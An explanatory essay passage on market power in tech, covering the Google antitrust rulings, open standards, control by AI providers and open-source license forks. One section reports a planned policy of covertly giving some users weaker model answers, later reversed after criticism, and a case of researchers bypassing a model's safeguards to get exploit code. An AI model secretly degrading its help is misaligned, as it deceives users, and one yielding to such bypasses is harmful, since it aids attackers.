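The US government sued Google in 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads beside search results. The judge found that the default agreements shut rivals out of much of the market and deprived them of the user queries they needed to improve. Rivals also earned less from ads and had less reason to invest. Google could raise its ad prices without fear of losing business, and the profits helped pay for the defaults.

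Mehta illustrated the power of defaults with Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default search engine and has an 80% share, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). This figure exaggerates the effect somewhat, because people who care which search engine they use may also be more likely to replace Edge. Mehta also accepted that Google was widely seen as the best search engine in the country, so the ruling doesn't establish how much share Google would have lost without the payments.

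In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) set out what Google would have to do.

| What the government asked for | Mehta's decision |
|---|---|
| An end to exclusive distribution contracts | Yes. Google also can't make payments depend on keeping its products in place for more than a year |
| An end to payments for default placement | No |
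| A forced sale of the Chrome browser, and possibly of Android later | No |
| Access for competitors to Google's search data | Partly. Google must share some data about web pages and users' behavior, but no advertising data |
| A right for competitors to show Google's results and ads while they build their own | Yes, largely on ordinary commercial terms |
| Screens that ask users to choose a search engine | No |
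| A term of up to ten years | Six years |

Mehta allowed the payments because ending them would almost certainly cause substantial, in some cases crippling, harm to the companies that receive them. Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs supporting the government, replies that Apple, Samsung and Verizon would manage fine without the money. That is probably true, but the list omits smaller partners such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. A company like Mozilla can depend on Google's money while offering an alternative to Google's browser.

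In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia entered the final judgment and explained which competitors could receive the data. They must meet security standards, pose no risk to national security, show that they plan to compete with Google, and requalify every year. Mehta expected established competitors such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to qualify easily.

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the monopoly verdict overturned and says it competed on the merits, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). State enforcers want to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine, arguing that it otherwise stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct," according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want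 DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9. Even if the appeal changes nothing, Mehta is prepared to reconsider a payment ban if the other remedies fail to restore competition, the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes.

The search case shows a gap in the five conditions. The third is that users can take their belongings when they leave, but people who have nothing to take may still stay with the default. The first condition covers this problem better, because a few phone and browser makers control the defaults and a new search engine can't build a substitute.

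### Advertising

Many sites on the open web depend on advertising revenue, so whoever runs the ad market has power over them. A news site typically uses one program to manage its ad space and an exchange to auction that space to advertisers. Google owned a leading product of each kind. Vaheesan explains that Google made publishers use its program, DFP, to get access to its exchange, AdX, which they could hardly do without. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that this tie was illegal and described it as coercive.

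Brinkema's decision on remedies, made public in September 2026, left Google's business intact, as in the search case. Brinkema instead ordered changes to Google's behavior, meant to limit how far it can favor itself and the ads that run through its own servers, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*. US enforcers have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up a large technology company, as Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* notes.

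A publisher in this position can publish freely but depends on one company to get paid. HTTP and HTML have no rules about ad auctions, so the web's openness did not protect publishers from this dependence.

### What technical standards can do

Nottingham defines centralization as the ability of one entity or a small group to exclusively observe, capture, control or profit from some function of the internet. He argues that engineers can't prevent this through protocol design alone, because the causes are often economic or legal. Nobody has to adopt a standard, and TCP/IP and HTTP work just as well for a closed service as for an open one. Decentralizing one function may also move control somewhere else. Cryptocurrencies, for example, replaced central banks with software, but in many of them a few people hold much of the money or the voting power.

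Nottingham thinks some centralization is useful or unavoidable. For example, every domain name has to lead to the same place for everyone, which requires a single master list that a body called ICANN oversees.

Engineers can still shift power by changing a standard. Early HTTP traffic was readable, so the companies that carried it could inspect or change pages. HTTPS, the encrypted version, largely ended this. By February 2019, encrypted connections made up most of the traffic in North America, according to Labovitz's slides. The change took power away from network operators without a lawsuit or a new law, though they can still block or slow down a site.

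Standards can also make it easier to leave a service. Nottingham recommends specifying a function completely enough that one supplier can replace another, and standardizing the features companies use to keep users, such as contact lists. But standardization can go too far. Web standards are now so complex that few organizations can afford to build a browser from scratch, and most browsers share Google's Chromium code. Optional extensions are also risky, because a powerful company can add its own and make everyone else follow. If companies ignore a standard, Nottingham sees a role for laws that require them to connect with other services.

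### Why podcasts stayed more dispersed

Podcasts use an open format called RSS. A podcaster publishes a feed, a small file that lists the episodes and the address of each recording. A listener's app checks the file from time to time and downloads new episodes. Any app can read any public feed, and the recordings can sit on any web server.

Large companies have had a lot of influence over podcasting without controlling it. Apple added a podcast directory to iTunes in 2005, and for years it was the main place to get listed. But the directory only linked to the feeds, so if Apple had removed a show, listeners could still have subscribed by typing in the feed's address. Spotify later tried exclusivity, most famously by buying the rights to Joe Rogan's show in 2020, but other podcasters could still publish as before, and Spotify let the show return to other services in 2024.

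Most of the five conditions hold for podcasts. Storing audio is cheap, and many companies offer it. A podcaster who changes hosts can redirect the old feed to the new one, so the audience follows without doing anything. RSS has needed few changes, so nobody depends on a sponsor to pay for the next version. Apple made its money from devices, and free podcasts made the devices more attractive, so Apple had little reason to close the format.

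Podcasting also differs from email in a way the conditions leave out. Anyone can email a stranger, so recipients need spam filters, and filters favor large providers. Podcast listeners receive only the shows they subscribe to, so podcasting never needed a gatekeeper against spam.

Podcasting may have stayed open in its early years because it earned too little for anyone to bother capturing it. That doesn't explain why Spotify's exclusive deals failed to close the medium once there was more money in it. The strongest threat now comes from YouTube, where many people watch podcasts as video. A show's subscribers there are subscribed to a YouTube channel, and the podcaster can't redirect them to another service. If audiences keep moving to YouTube, podcasting could become concentrated even though RSS remains open.

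### The ladder and the closed structure

Konwinski draws an optimistic lesson from the internet's history. Because no company owned the foundations, entrepreneurs could build on them without fear of exclusion, and industries emerged that nobody had planned. Brookings agrees that openness made this possible, but argues that today's large platforms used open standards and open access to broadband to grow, then kept others from doing the same by building closed systems on top of the open ones.

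Both accounts are right about Google. It could challenge AltaVista because it needed nobody's permission, and it later paid to make it harder for the next challenger. Open protocols kept entry legal and technically easy, but not commercially realistic.

The ladder story fits email less well than search and advertising. Courts found illegal conduct in search and advertising, but email became concentrated largely because of spam and the cost of dealing with it. Because the causes differ, a ban on exclusive contracts does nothing for a small mail server, and a better spam standard would not change the default search engine on iPhones.

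AI chatbots have since become the first serious threat to Google search in years, and their makers could reach the public over the open web without Google's permission. Mehta wrote in 2025 that they might be "game changers." But Google also has a chatbot, Gemini, and could have secured its place on phones with the same kind of exclusive contract. Mehta therefore extended the ban on those contracts to Gemini, though Google may still pay for placement.

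## Democratizing use: what people gain from access and what the provider keeps

People use AI models in three main ways. They open an app such as ChatGPT, free or with a subscription. They use software that calls a model through an API, as the lawyer's drafting program does. Or they run an open-weight model on their own machine, which requires suitable hardware but frees them from most of a provider's later decisions. With an app or an API, the provider keeps making decisions that affect users after they sign up.

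| What the provider decides | In an app | Through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Subscription fees, usage limits, and which models free users get | Price per token and limits on volume |
| Content rules | What the model refuses, and standing instructions the user may never see | What the model refuses, though developers can add their own instructions |
| Eligible countries | Where people can open an account | Which countries, and sometimes which owners, can buy |
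| Model changes | Can replace a model overnight | Usually lets developers keep a dated version until it retires that version |
| Logging | How long it keeps chats and whether it trains on them | How long it keeps requests, often with stricter limits in the contract |
| Termination | Can close one person's account | Can cut off a company and, through it, all of that company's customers |

OpenAI used its control over model changes in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed older models from ChatGPT the same day. Some users were attached to GPT-4o, one of the removed models, and complained. OpenAI restored it for paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Developers could still pay for access to it through the API.

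API customers can have more to lose from termination. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude models that Windsurf, a maker of coding software, had been using, with less than a week's notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve any company that is more than half owned from China or another unsupported country, wherever the company is based.

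One launch can involve most of the decisions in the table. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Subscribers would get the model for two weeks and then pay extra. Requests about cybersecurity, and most of those about biology and chemistry, would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Business customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, even if they reached Fable through another company's cloud. Anthropic also offered the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, as Mythos 5, but only to partners it chose.

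### How many people use AI, and where

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, and more than 100 million of them paid, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The true number of people may be lower because OpenAI's method can count someone with several accounts or devices more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August, up from 400 million in May 2025, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 1 billion monthly users, Google teases what’s next* (2026). Monthly counts are easier to inflate than weekly ones because they include anyone who visited even once that month.

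"How People Use ChatGPT", a 2025 study by economists at OpenAI and several universities, found that by May 2025 ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Google's *How Gemini is speaking the language of Southeast Asia* (Chadha and Saini, 2026) reports that the number of active users in the region more than doubled in a year.

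Richer countries are still well ahead in AI use. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025, 24.7% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI, compared with 14.1% in the global South, and that the gap had widened slightly since the first half. The gap can widen even if use grows at a faster rate in the South, because fast growth from a low base may add fewer users per hundred people than slow growth from a high one.

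There are similar gaps within countries. In a Pew Research Center survey in early 2025, about half of American adults with a college degree had tried ChatGPT, compared with 18% of those who had not gone beyond high school. Education is only a rough stand-in for income, and these figures are old for such a fast-growing product. Money affects the quality of access more directly. Only about one in twelve ChatGPT users pays, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's best public model as available to subscribers on paid plans, with no mention of free users.

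### Whether access narrows advantages

Early evidence suggested that AI helps weaker workers most. In "Generative AI at Work" (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. The company introduced an assistant that read each chat and suggested replies. It did so in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average. In the 2023 version of the paper, which put the average at 14%, novices and low-skilled agents gained 34%, while the best and most experienced agents gained little. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

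The assistant had learned from past chats, including the best agents' replies, and it spread those agents' habits to the others. This works well when a company has thousands of similar problems and a record of good answers.

A larger set of experiments with programmers found a similar pattern. Kevin Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Each trial gave a randomly chosen group access to an AI coding assistant. Developers with access completed about 26% more tasks, though the estimate was imprecise. Less experienced developers gained more.

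An experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya had a different result. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some owners a business adviser on WhatsApp, built on GPT-4, and the others an ordinary business guide. The average effect on revenue and profit was about zero. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained 15 to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, and those who had been struggling lost 8 to 10%. The struggling owners appear, from the chat logs, to have asked about harder problems. Unlike a support agent, who gets a suggested answer to a question a customer has already asked, a shopkeeper has to decide what to ask and whether the advice makes sense.

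A widely quoted 2024 paper by an MIT student also reported that AI helped the best scientists most, but the paper shouldn't count as evidence because MIT said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

All these experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so their effect sizes are out of date. Better models might give struggling shopkeepers better advice. They might also be most useful to people who can direct long, complex projects, which would increase skilled users' advantage.

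### Gains in ability and gains in bargaining power

Even when AI makes a person more productive, somebody else may get the benefit. Suppose a translator charges $200 for a job that takes four hours, or $50 an hour. With AI, the job takes two hours. If no other translator has the tool, this one can keep charging $200 and earn $100 an hour. If they all have it, competition may push the price down to $100, which saves the client $100 and puts the translator back at $50 an hour. The translator can work faster but has no more bargaining power, and may need to find twice as many jobs to earn the same income.

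Danish data suggest that workers had received little of the gain from chatbots by 2024. For "Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time. The effect on earnings was close to zero, and Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3 to 7% of the productivity gains reached workers as higher pay. Wages adjust slowly, so a later study could find a larger effect.

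Some workers may even weaken their own position. The best customer-support agents supplied the examples that an AI assistant used to make novices more productive, but they gained little from using it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should pay such workers for their data.

People may also become dependent on continued access. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with math practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without one, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely eliminated the gap in exam scores. In a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI help averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with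 67% for those without. Users who have not learned to do the work alone lose more when a provider raises its price or withdraws a model.

Access can improve someone's bargaining position when the other side already had expert help. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may use a chatbot to find out that an eviction notice is invalid. The landlord can use the same chatbot, but probably already had a lawyer. In Shevlane's workplace-surveillance example, by contrast, the tool is useful mainly to the side that already has authority.

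### Weaker answers that users could not detect

Anthropic at first planned to have Fable 5 give some customers worse answers without telling them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage from the system card, the safety document that accompanied the model. The restriction applied to requests about building frontier language models, such as designing specialized chips or the software that spreads training across many machines. Anthropic said it might alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or make small changes to its weights. It also said that, unlike the restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user."

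Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic also gave a safety reason, which remains in the revised version of its *System Card* (2026). It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was.

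AI researchers objected within hours. A customer whose training software performed badly might spend weeks looking for a mistake without suspecting that the model had given weaker help than it could. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports the criticism. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried, so the frontier would advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

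By the next day Anthropic had backed down on the secrecy. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. It would now openly send suspected requests to Opus 4.8 and give API customers a reason for each refusal. But Anthropic kept the restriction. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, the company also defended it on national-security grounds, saying it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their chips.

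The safety concern may be sincere, but a wish to hold back competitors would lead to the same policy, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart. The retreat gave customers the information they need to decide whether to leave, but no say over which projects count as frontier development.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Two days later, on June 12, the US government used the same central control for its own purpose, ordering Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

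Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the order did little to keep this ability from foreigners. But nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down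 the problem.

Anthropic had given an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to about 200 organizations for defensive security work, and some of them kept access. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, citing Bloomberg, names Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos among those that did. Anthropic had also invited the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to join the program, but now told the agency it would not get access. Nobody outside the company knew exactly how it was deciding who got access. The order restricted foreigners, but it apparently let Anthropic decide which existing partners could continue.

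On June 26, the government let some US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

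Anthropic said it supports giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, but that this order did not meet that standard. Customers had no part in the process. A company in Brazil could follow every rule in its contract and still lose the model because of a letter it never saw, sent by a government that Brazilians don't elect.

Still, if Fable 5 had been as dangerous as the government feared, being able to switch it off in an evening would have been valuable. Firms may also have to know more about their users in the future. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises them to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

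### Whether users can simply switch

Defenders of commercial AI can reply that a provider has little power if its customers can easily leave. During the suspension, Fable users could switch to OpenAI, Google or an older Claude model the same evening. Competition also seems to have affected prices and terms. With version 5.2, Anthropic cut the price of its top Fable model from $10 and $50 per million tokens to $8 and $40. In September 2026, it had already eased some costs and added privacy protections for business customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presents these changes as a response to those customers' concerns.

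Consumers sometimes leave quickly. On February 28, 2026, just after OpenAI agreed to supply the US military, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app at nearly four times the previous day's rate, according to the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart. CTV News reported that OpenAI also reached a billion users later than planned, partly because of stronger rivals. But the protest did no lasting damage to ChatGPT, which grew from about 900 million weekly users in February to more than 1.2 billion by December.

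Gemini's growth is stronger evidence that users will try another chatbot, but Google could promote Gemini through Android and its other products, much as default placement helped its search engine. A start-up with an equally good chatbot would have had a harder time. Claude's app had 56 million monthly users in May 2026, when ChatGPT's reached 1 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reports Gemini App Is Its Fastest Product to 1 Billion Users*.

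Switching chatbots becomes harder as one stores more information about its user. After two years, it may have stored details about the user's job, health problems, writing style and current projects. ChatGPT lets users download their conversations, but another chatbot may not be able to do much with the file. Anthropic and Google have both offered ways to import memories from a competitor. In the simplest method, the user asks the old chatbot to write down what it remembers and pastes the answer into the new one. This transfers facts and preferences fairly well, but not connected apps, shared workspaces or automated tasks.

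European law helps only in part. Article 20 of the EU's data-protection regulation gives people the right to receive the personal data they have provided and take it to another company. Regulators interpret "provided" to include data a service collects by observing its users, but not conclusions it draws about them. A chat history would therefore usually count, but a profile the chatbot inferred from it might not.

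Businesses that build on a model can sometimes switch providers by editing a few lines of code, because many providers accept requests in a similar format. They then have to test everything again, since instructions that work well with one model may fail with another. If the provider hosts a version adapted to the customer's data, the customer normally can't take that version to a new provider. In a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, only 11% of businesses had changed providers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing provider. This suggests that the threat to leave is weaker in practice than the similar formats imply, although customers may also stay because their provider keeps improving.

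Competition gives the least protection to small groups with unusual needs. Anthropic could have lost every customer affected by its hidden restriction with little effect on its revenue. It changed course because people who were mostly unaffected complained in public. Switching to another big provider would not have helped those trying to build a competing model escape the underlying ban, since Anthropic said in its defense that such bans are standard across the industry.

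## Open-source software: shared code and concentrated platforms

An open-source license lets anyone run, study, change and share the code for any purpose without paying. The maker can change the terms for future versions but can't take back the versions it has already released. Unlike customers who leave a hosted AI service and lose access to the model, users of an open-source program can keep it if they fall out with its maker.

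Permissive open-source licenses, such as Apache 2.0 and BSD, require little more than credit, so a company may put the code into a closed product. Copyleft licenses, such as the GPL, require anyone who distributes a changed version to share its source code on the same terms. But a company that runs a changed GPL program on its own servers doesn't distribute it, so it can keep its changes secret. The Affero GPL (AGPL) requires such a company to offer the changed source code to people who use the program over a network.

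### The right to fork

These freedoms make it legal to fork a project, which means copying its code and continuing development independently. In *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, Foster (2024) quotes the programmer David Wheeler, who compares forking to a vote of no confidence in a parliament. In 2004, XFree86, a program that displayed windows on Unix and Linux screens, adopted a license that conflicted with the GPL. Developers and companies backed a fork called X.Org, and the original project died out.

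The threat of a fork can restrain a project's owner even if nobody carries it out, but its strength depends on how capable others are of doing so. A fork starts with the code but not the original's name, staff or customers, and someone has to fix its bugs and security holes for as long as people use it.

An owner's power also depends on who holds the copyright. Many companies ask outside contributors to sign agreements that let the companies release their work under different terms later. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has thousands of copyright holders and no such agreement, so nobody could realistically move it to a closed license.

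### Where open source dispersed power

In the early 1990s, a company that needed a powerful server usually bought one from Sun, IBM or HP, along with the seller's own version of Unix. Software for one version often needed changes to run on another. Windows ran on cheaper machines, but Microsoft owned it. Linux, which Linus Torvalds began in 1991, also ran on cheap machines, and anyone could copy or sell it. By the end of 2017, all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers ran it. In 2010, Oracle bought Sun, which had depended on selling expensive machines and software together.

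No single company replaced Sun as the owner of the system. Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical all sell support for versions of Linux, and many companies pay programmers to work on the kernel. Users can also switch suppliers. In December 2020 Red Hat, by then part of IBM, said it would end CentOS Linux, a free equivalent of its commercial product. Within about six months, other developers had released two replacements, AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux.

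But Linux also helped Amazon and Google fill their data centers with cheap servers without paying a license fee for each one. It weakened the companies that controlled server operating systems while lowering costs for the companies that would dominate cloud computing.

Open source also seems to help people start companies. *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship* (Wright, Nagle and Greenstein, 2023) compared countries' participation in GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with the number of technology companies founded there a year later. More participation led to more new companies. Countries with many programmers may have more start-ups anyway, so the study used instrumental variables, which are outside influences on participation that should not affect start-ups in any other way. Wright and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in participation leads to 0.6% more financing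 deals and 0.3% more acquisitions of technology companies. However, open source seems to add to a country's existing resources rather than replace them, so it may do less for countries that lack skilled workers or investors.

A start-up may be free to copy a program and still be sued by a patent owner, so access to code is not always the main barrier to entry. In 2005 IBM and an industry group set up a pool of patents that open-source developers could use without paying. Wen, Ceccagnoli and Forman, in *Patent Commons, Thickets, and Open Source Software Entry by Start-Up Firms*, found that start-ups released more open-source products in markets where the pool covered more patents. The effect was larger where a few firms held most of the patents. This fits the idea that openness disperses power most when it opens up the thing that gives incumbents their control.

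### A large value from a small group

"The Value of Open Source Software" (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates that rewriting widely used open-source code once would cost $4.15 billion, but that the code is worth $8.8 trillion to the companies that use it, according to the passage Willison (2024) quotes. The second figure is about 2,100 times the first because it is based on each company separately replacing the code it uses. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. The $8.8 trillion estimate does not predict what companies would actually spend without open source, because many would probably buy the same product from one seller.

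Hoffmann and colleagues also found that 5% of open-source developers created 96% of the value to users. That is about 3,000 people, according to heise online's *Harvard study*. So very few people can have the knowledge to maintain a program that millions have the right to change. An employer that hires those few gains influence that is not visible in the license.

### How a free database becomes somebody else's product

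Cloud computing has put small software companies in competition with much larger ones. A small company might release a database under a permissive license and earn money from support, extra features and a hosted version. A cloud company can then offer the same database as a managed service, in which it installs, updates and backs up the software for customers. The license does not require the cloud company to pay the database's maker.

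Suppose also that a customer pays $1,000 a month for the hosted database, of which $600 covers the machines. If the maker rents the machines from the cloud company, the cloud company gets $600 and the maker has $400 left to pay its programmers. If the customer buys from the cloud company instead, the cloud company gets the full $1,000. The customer probably already has an account with the cloud company.

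The maker may respond by restricting the license for new versions so that competitors can't sell them as a service. The cloud company and other users can then fork the last open version. *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source* (Foster and Germonprez, 2026) explains the cloud companies' advantage much as Teece would. These companies make money from hosting, support and scale, and do not need to own the software.

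### Elasticsearch and OpenSearch

Elasticsearch is a program for searching large collections of data, such as a shop's products or a server's activity logs. Elastic, the company behind it, released it under the Apache 2.0 license. In 2015 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, launched a managed version called Amazon Elasticsearch Service.

In Elastic's *Amazon: NOT OK*, founder Shay Banon objected most to the name of Amazon's service. He wrote that customers thought the two companies ran it together and that Amazon's chief technology officer had wrongly said so on Twitter. Elastic sued over the trademark. It also complained that Amazon had imitated its paid features and distributed code that Elastic believed someone had copied from its commercial product.

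In January 2021 Elastic announced that new versions of Elasticsearch, starting with 7.11, would no longer be open source. Users could choose between two licenses. One forbade selling the software as a managed service, and the other required anyone who did so to publish the code used to run the service, as DevClass' *Elasticsearch will be open source again as CTO declares changed landscape* explains. Amazon was unlikely to publish code that runs part of its cloud, so neither license gave it a practical way to sell the new versions as a managed service.

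Elastic had promised in 2018 never to change the license of this code. AWS's *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch* quotes the promise and rejects the claim that Amazon forced Elastic to break it. It lists improvements that AWS had offered to the original project and says Elastic simply wanted a bigger business with fewer competitors. Both companies were defending their own interests, and their accounts are compatible, since Amazon could have been misusing the Elasticsearch name while Elastic wanted to limit competition.

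AWS forked Elasticsearch 7.10 and published it as OpenSearch in April 2021. The fork involved 650 sets of changes, about 56,000 files and more than 4.5 million lines of code, according to OpenSearch's *Give back and go forward* (2024). A stable version followed in July. Customers of the managed service had little to do, because AWS kept it compatible with their existing programs and only changed its name, as AWS's *Introducing OpenSearch* had promised. Elastic made moving harder for others by changing the libraries that connect applications to Elasticsearch so that they would not work with OpenSearch, and OpenSearch had to create its own, according to Socket's *Developers Burned by Elasticsearch License Change Aren't Going Back*.

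Elastic and Amazon settled the trademark case in February 2022. In August 2024 Elastic added the AGPL as a third license option, which made Elasticsearch open source again. Elastic wrote that the earlier license restriction had been painful but "it worked," because Amazon was now committed to its own fork and customers no longer confused the two products. By this account, Elastic won back its name, and Amazon kept a version of the software to sell. A trademark settlement might have achieved most of this without the license change.

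The financial benefits of such changes are also doubtful. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) compared publicly traded companies, including Elastic and MongoDB, before and after they restricted their licenses. According to a summary on Slashdot, their revenue grew at about the same rate afterward. The sample was small, and growth might have slowed if the companies had kept their old licenses.

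*How platform owner entry affects open source contribution?* (Li, 2025) used the staged introduction of AWS's Elasticsearch service as a natural experiment. Existing outside contributors did less work on the project, but new ones more than made up for it. A project can therefore attract more volunteers while its maker loses sales.

### Redis, Valkey and control of the forks

Redis, a database that keeps data in memory for speed, went through the same sequence faster. Its maker, also called Redis, restricted the license on March 20, 2024, and the Valkey fork appeared eight days later. Foster (2026), in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*, found that 12 people from other companies had regularly contributed to Redis in the year before the change, and none did in the six months after it. Foster also counted 52 regular contributors to Valkey from 13 companies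 in its first year, 22 of whom had worked on Redis. Redis added the AGPL, an open-source license, as a licensing option in May 2025.

Foster's earlier study measured who wrote the code in three forks. The third began in 2023, when HashiCorp restricted Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers. The table gives shares of the lines added.

| Original project | Maker's share in the year before the change | Fork | Largest contributors to the fork |
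|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | Elastic, 96% | OpenSearch | Amazon, 80% in the first year and 63% in 2023–24 |
| Terraform | HashiCorp, 93% | OpenTofu | Spacelift, 55% in the first year |
| Redis | Redis, 80% | Valkey | Google, 41%, and Amazon, 18%, in the first six months |

Counting lines of code can mislead. Google's share of Valkey came mostly from two formatting changes, and Amazon had 13 of the project's 29 people, by far the most of any company. Redis's 80% also reflects a few very large changes, since regular contributors from other companies made nearly twice as many changes as Redis employees.

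It isn't clear that the OpenSearch fork became much less dependent on Amazon during those years. Amazon's share of the lines of code fell, which Foster sees as progress, but the share of separate changes made by Amazon's frequent contributors rose from 34% to 49%.

Amazon handed OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared projects, in September 2024. A year later the technical committee had 15 members, including people from SAP, Uber and IBM, but an AWS director chaired the governing board, according to The Linux Foundation's *OpenSearch Software Foundation Marks 1-Year Anniversary with Community Growth* (2025). OpenSearch (2026) reports that more than 400 organizations now contribute. That number does not show how much work each does or whether they could continue the project without Amazon's staff.

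Placing a project in a neutral foundation doesn't guarantee its independence from a single company. Linkerd, a tool for managing traffic between programs, belonged to such a foundation, but everyone who maintained it worked for one company, Buoyant. In February 2024 Buoyant limited the ready-to-use stable releases to its own customers. The source code stayed open, so Buoyant broke no license, but other users had to build and test releases themselves. Foster and Germonprez report that Buoyant doubled its recurring revenue and hired more maintainers with some of the money. The restriction may therefore have kept the project alive while making its users more dependent on Buoyant.

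OpenTofu is a more encouraging case because its main backers, Spacelift, Env0 and Scalr, are much smaller than Amazon, and none of its regular contributors had worked on Terraform before. But these companies sold services built around Terraform, which gave them a strong reason to share the cost. Sometimes nobody forks the software. When MongoDB restricted its database in 2018, Amazon built a separate product, DocumentDB, that works with programs written for MongoDB.

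### Android: open code and closed apps

Google gives away the basic code of Android, so a manufacturer can legally build a phone from it without Google's permission. A phone with only this code can make calls and browse the web, but most buyers outside China also expect Google's app store, Maps and YouTube, which are not open source. Many other popular apps won't work properly without Google Play Services, a closed program that handles functions such as notifications and location.

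Google used this dependence in its contracts. In 2018 the European Commission found that Google had required manufacturers to install its search app and the Chrome browser to get a license for its app store. It had also paid some manufacturers and mobile networks to install no other search app. Manufacturers that wanted Google's apps also had to sign an anti-fragmentation agreement, which barred them from selling even one device with an unapproved version of Android. The Commission found that these agreements kept several large manufacturers from selling devices with Fire OS, Amazon's fork of Android. Amazon had the money and the programmers to maintain a fork, but it could not get other companies to put it on their phones.

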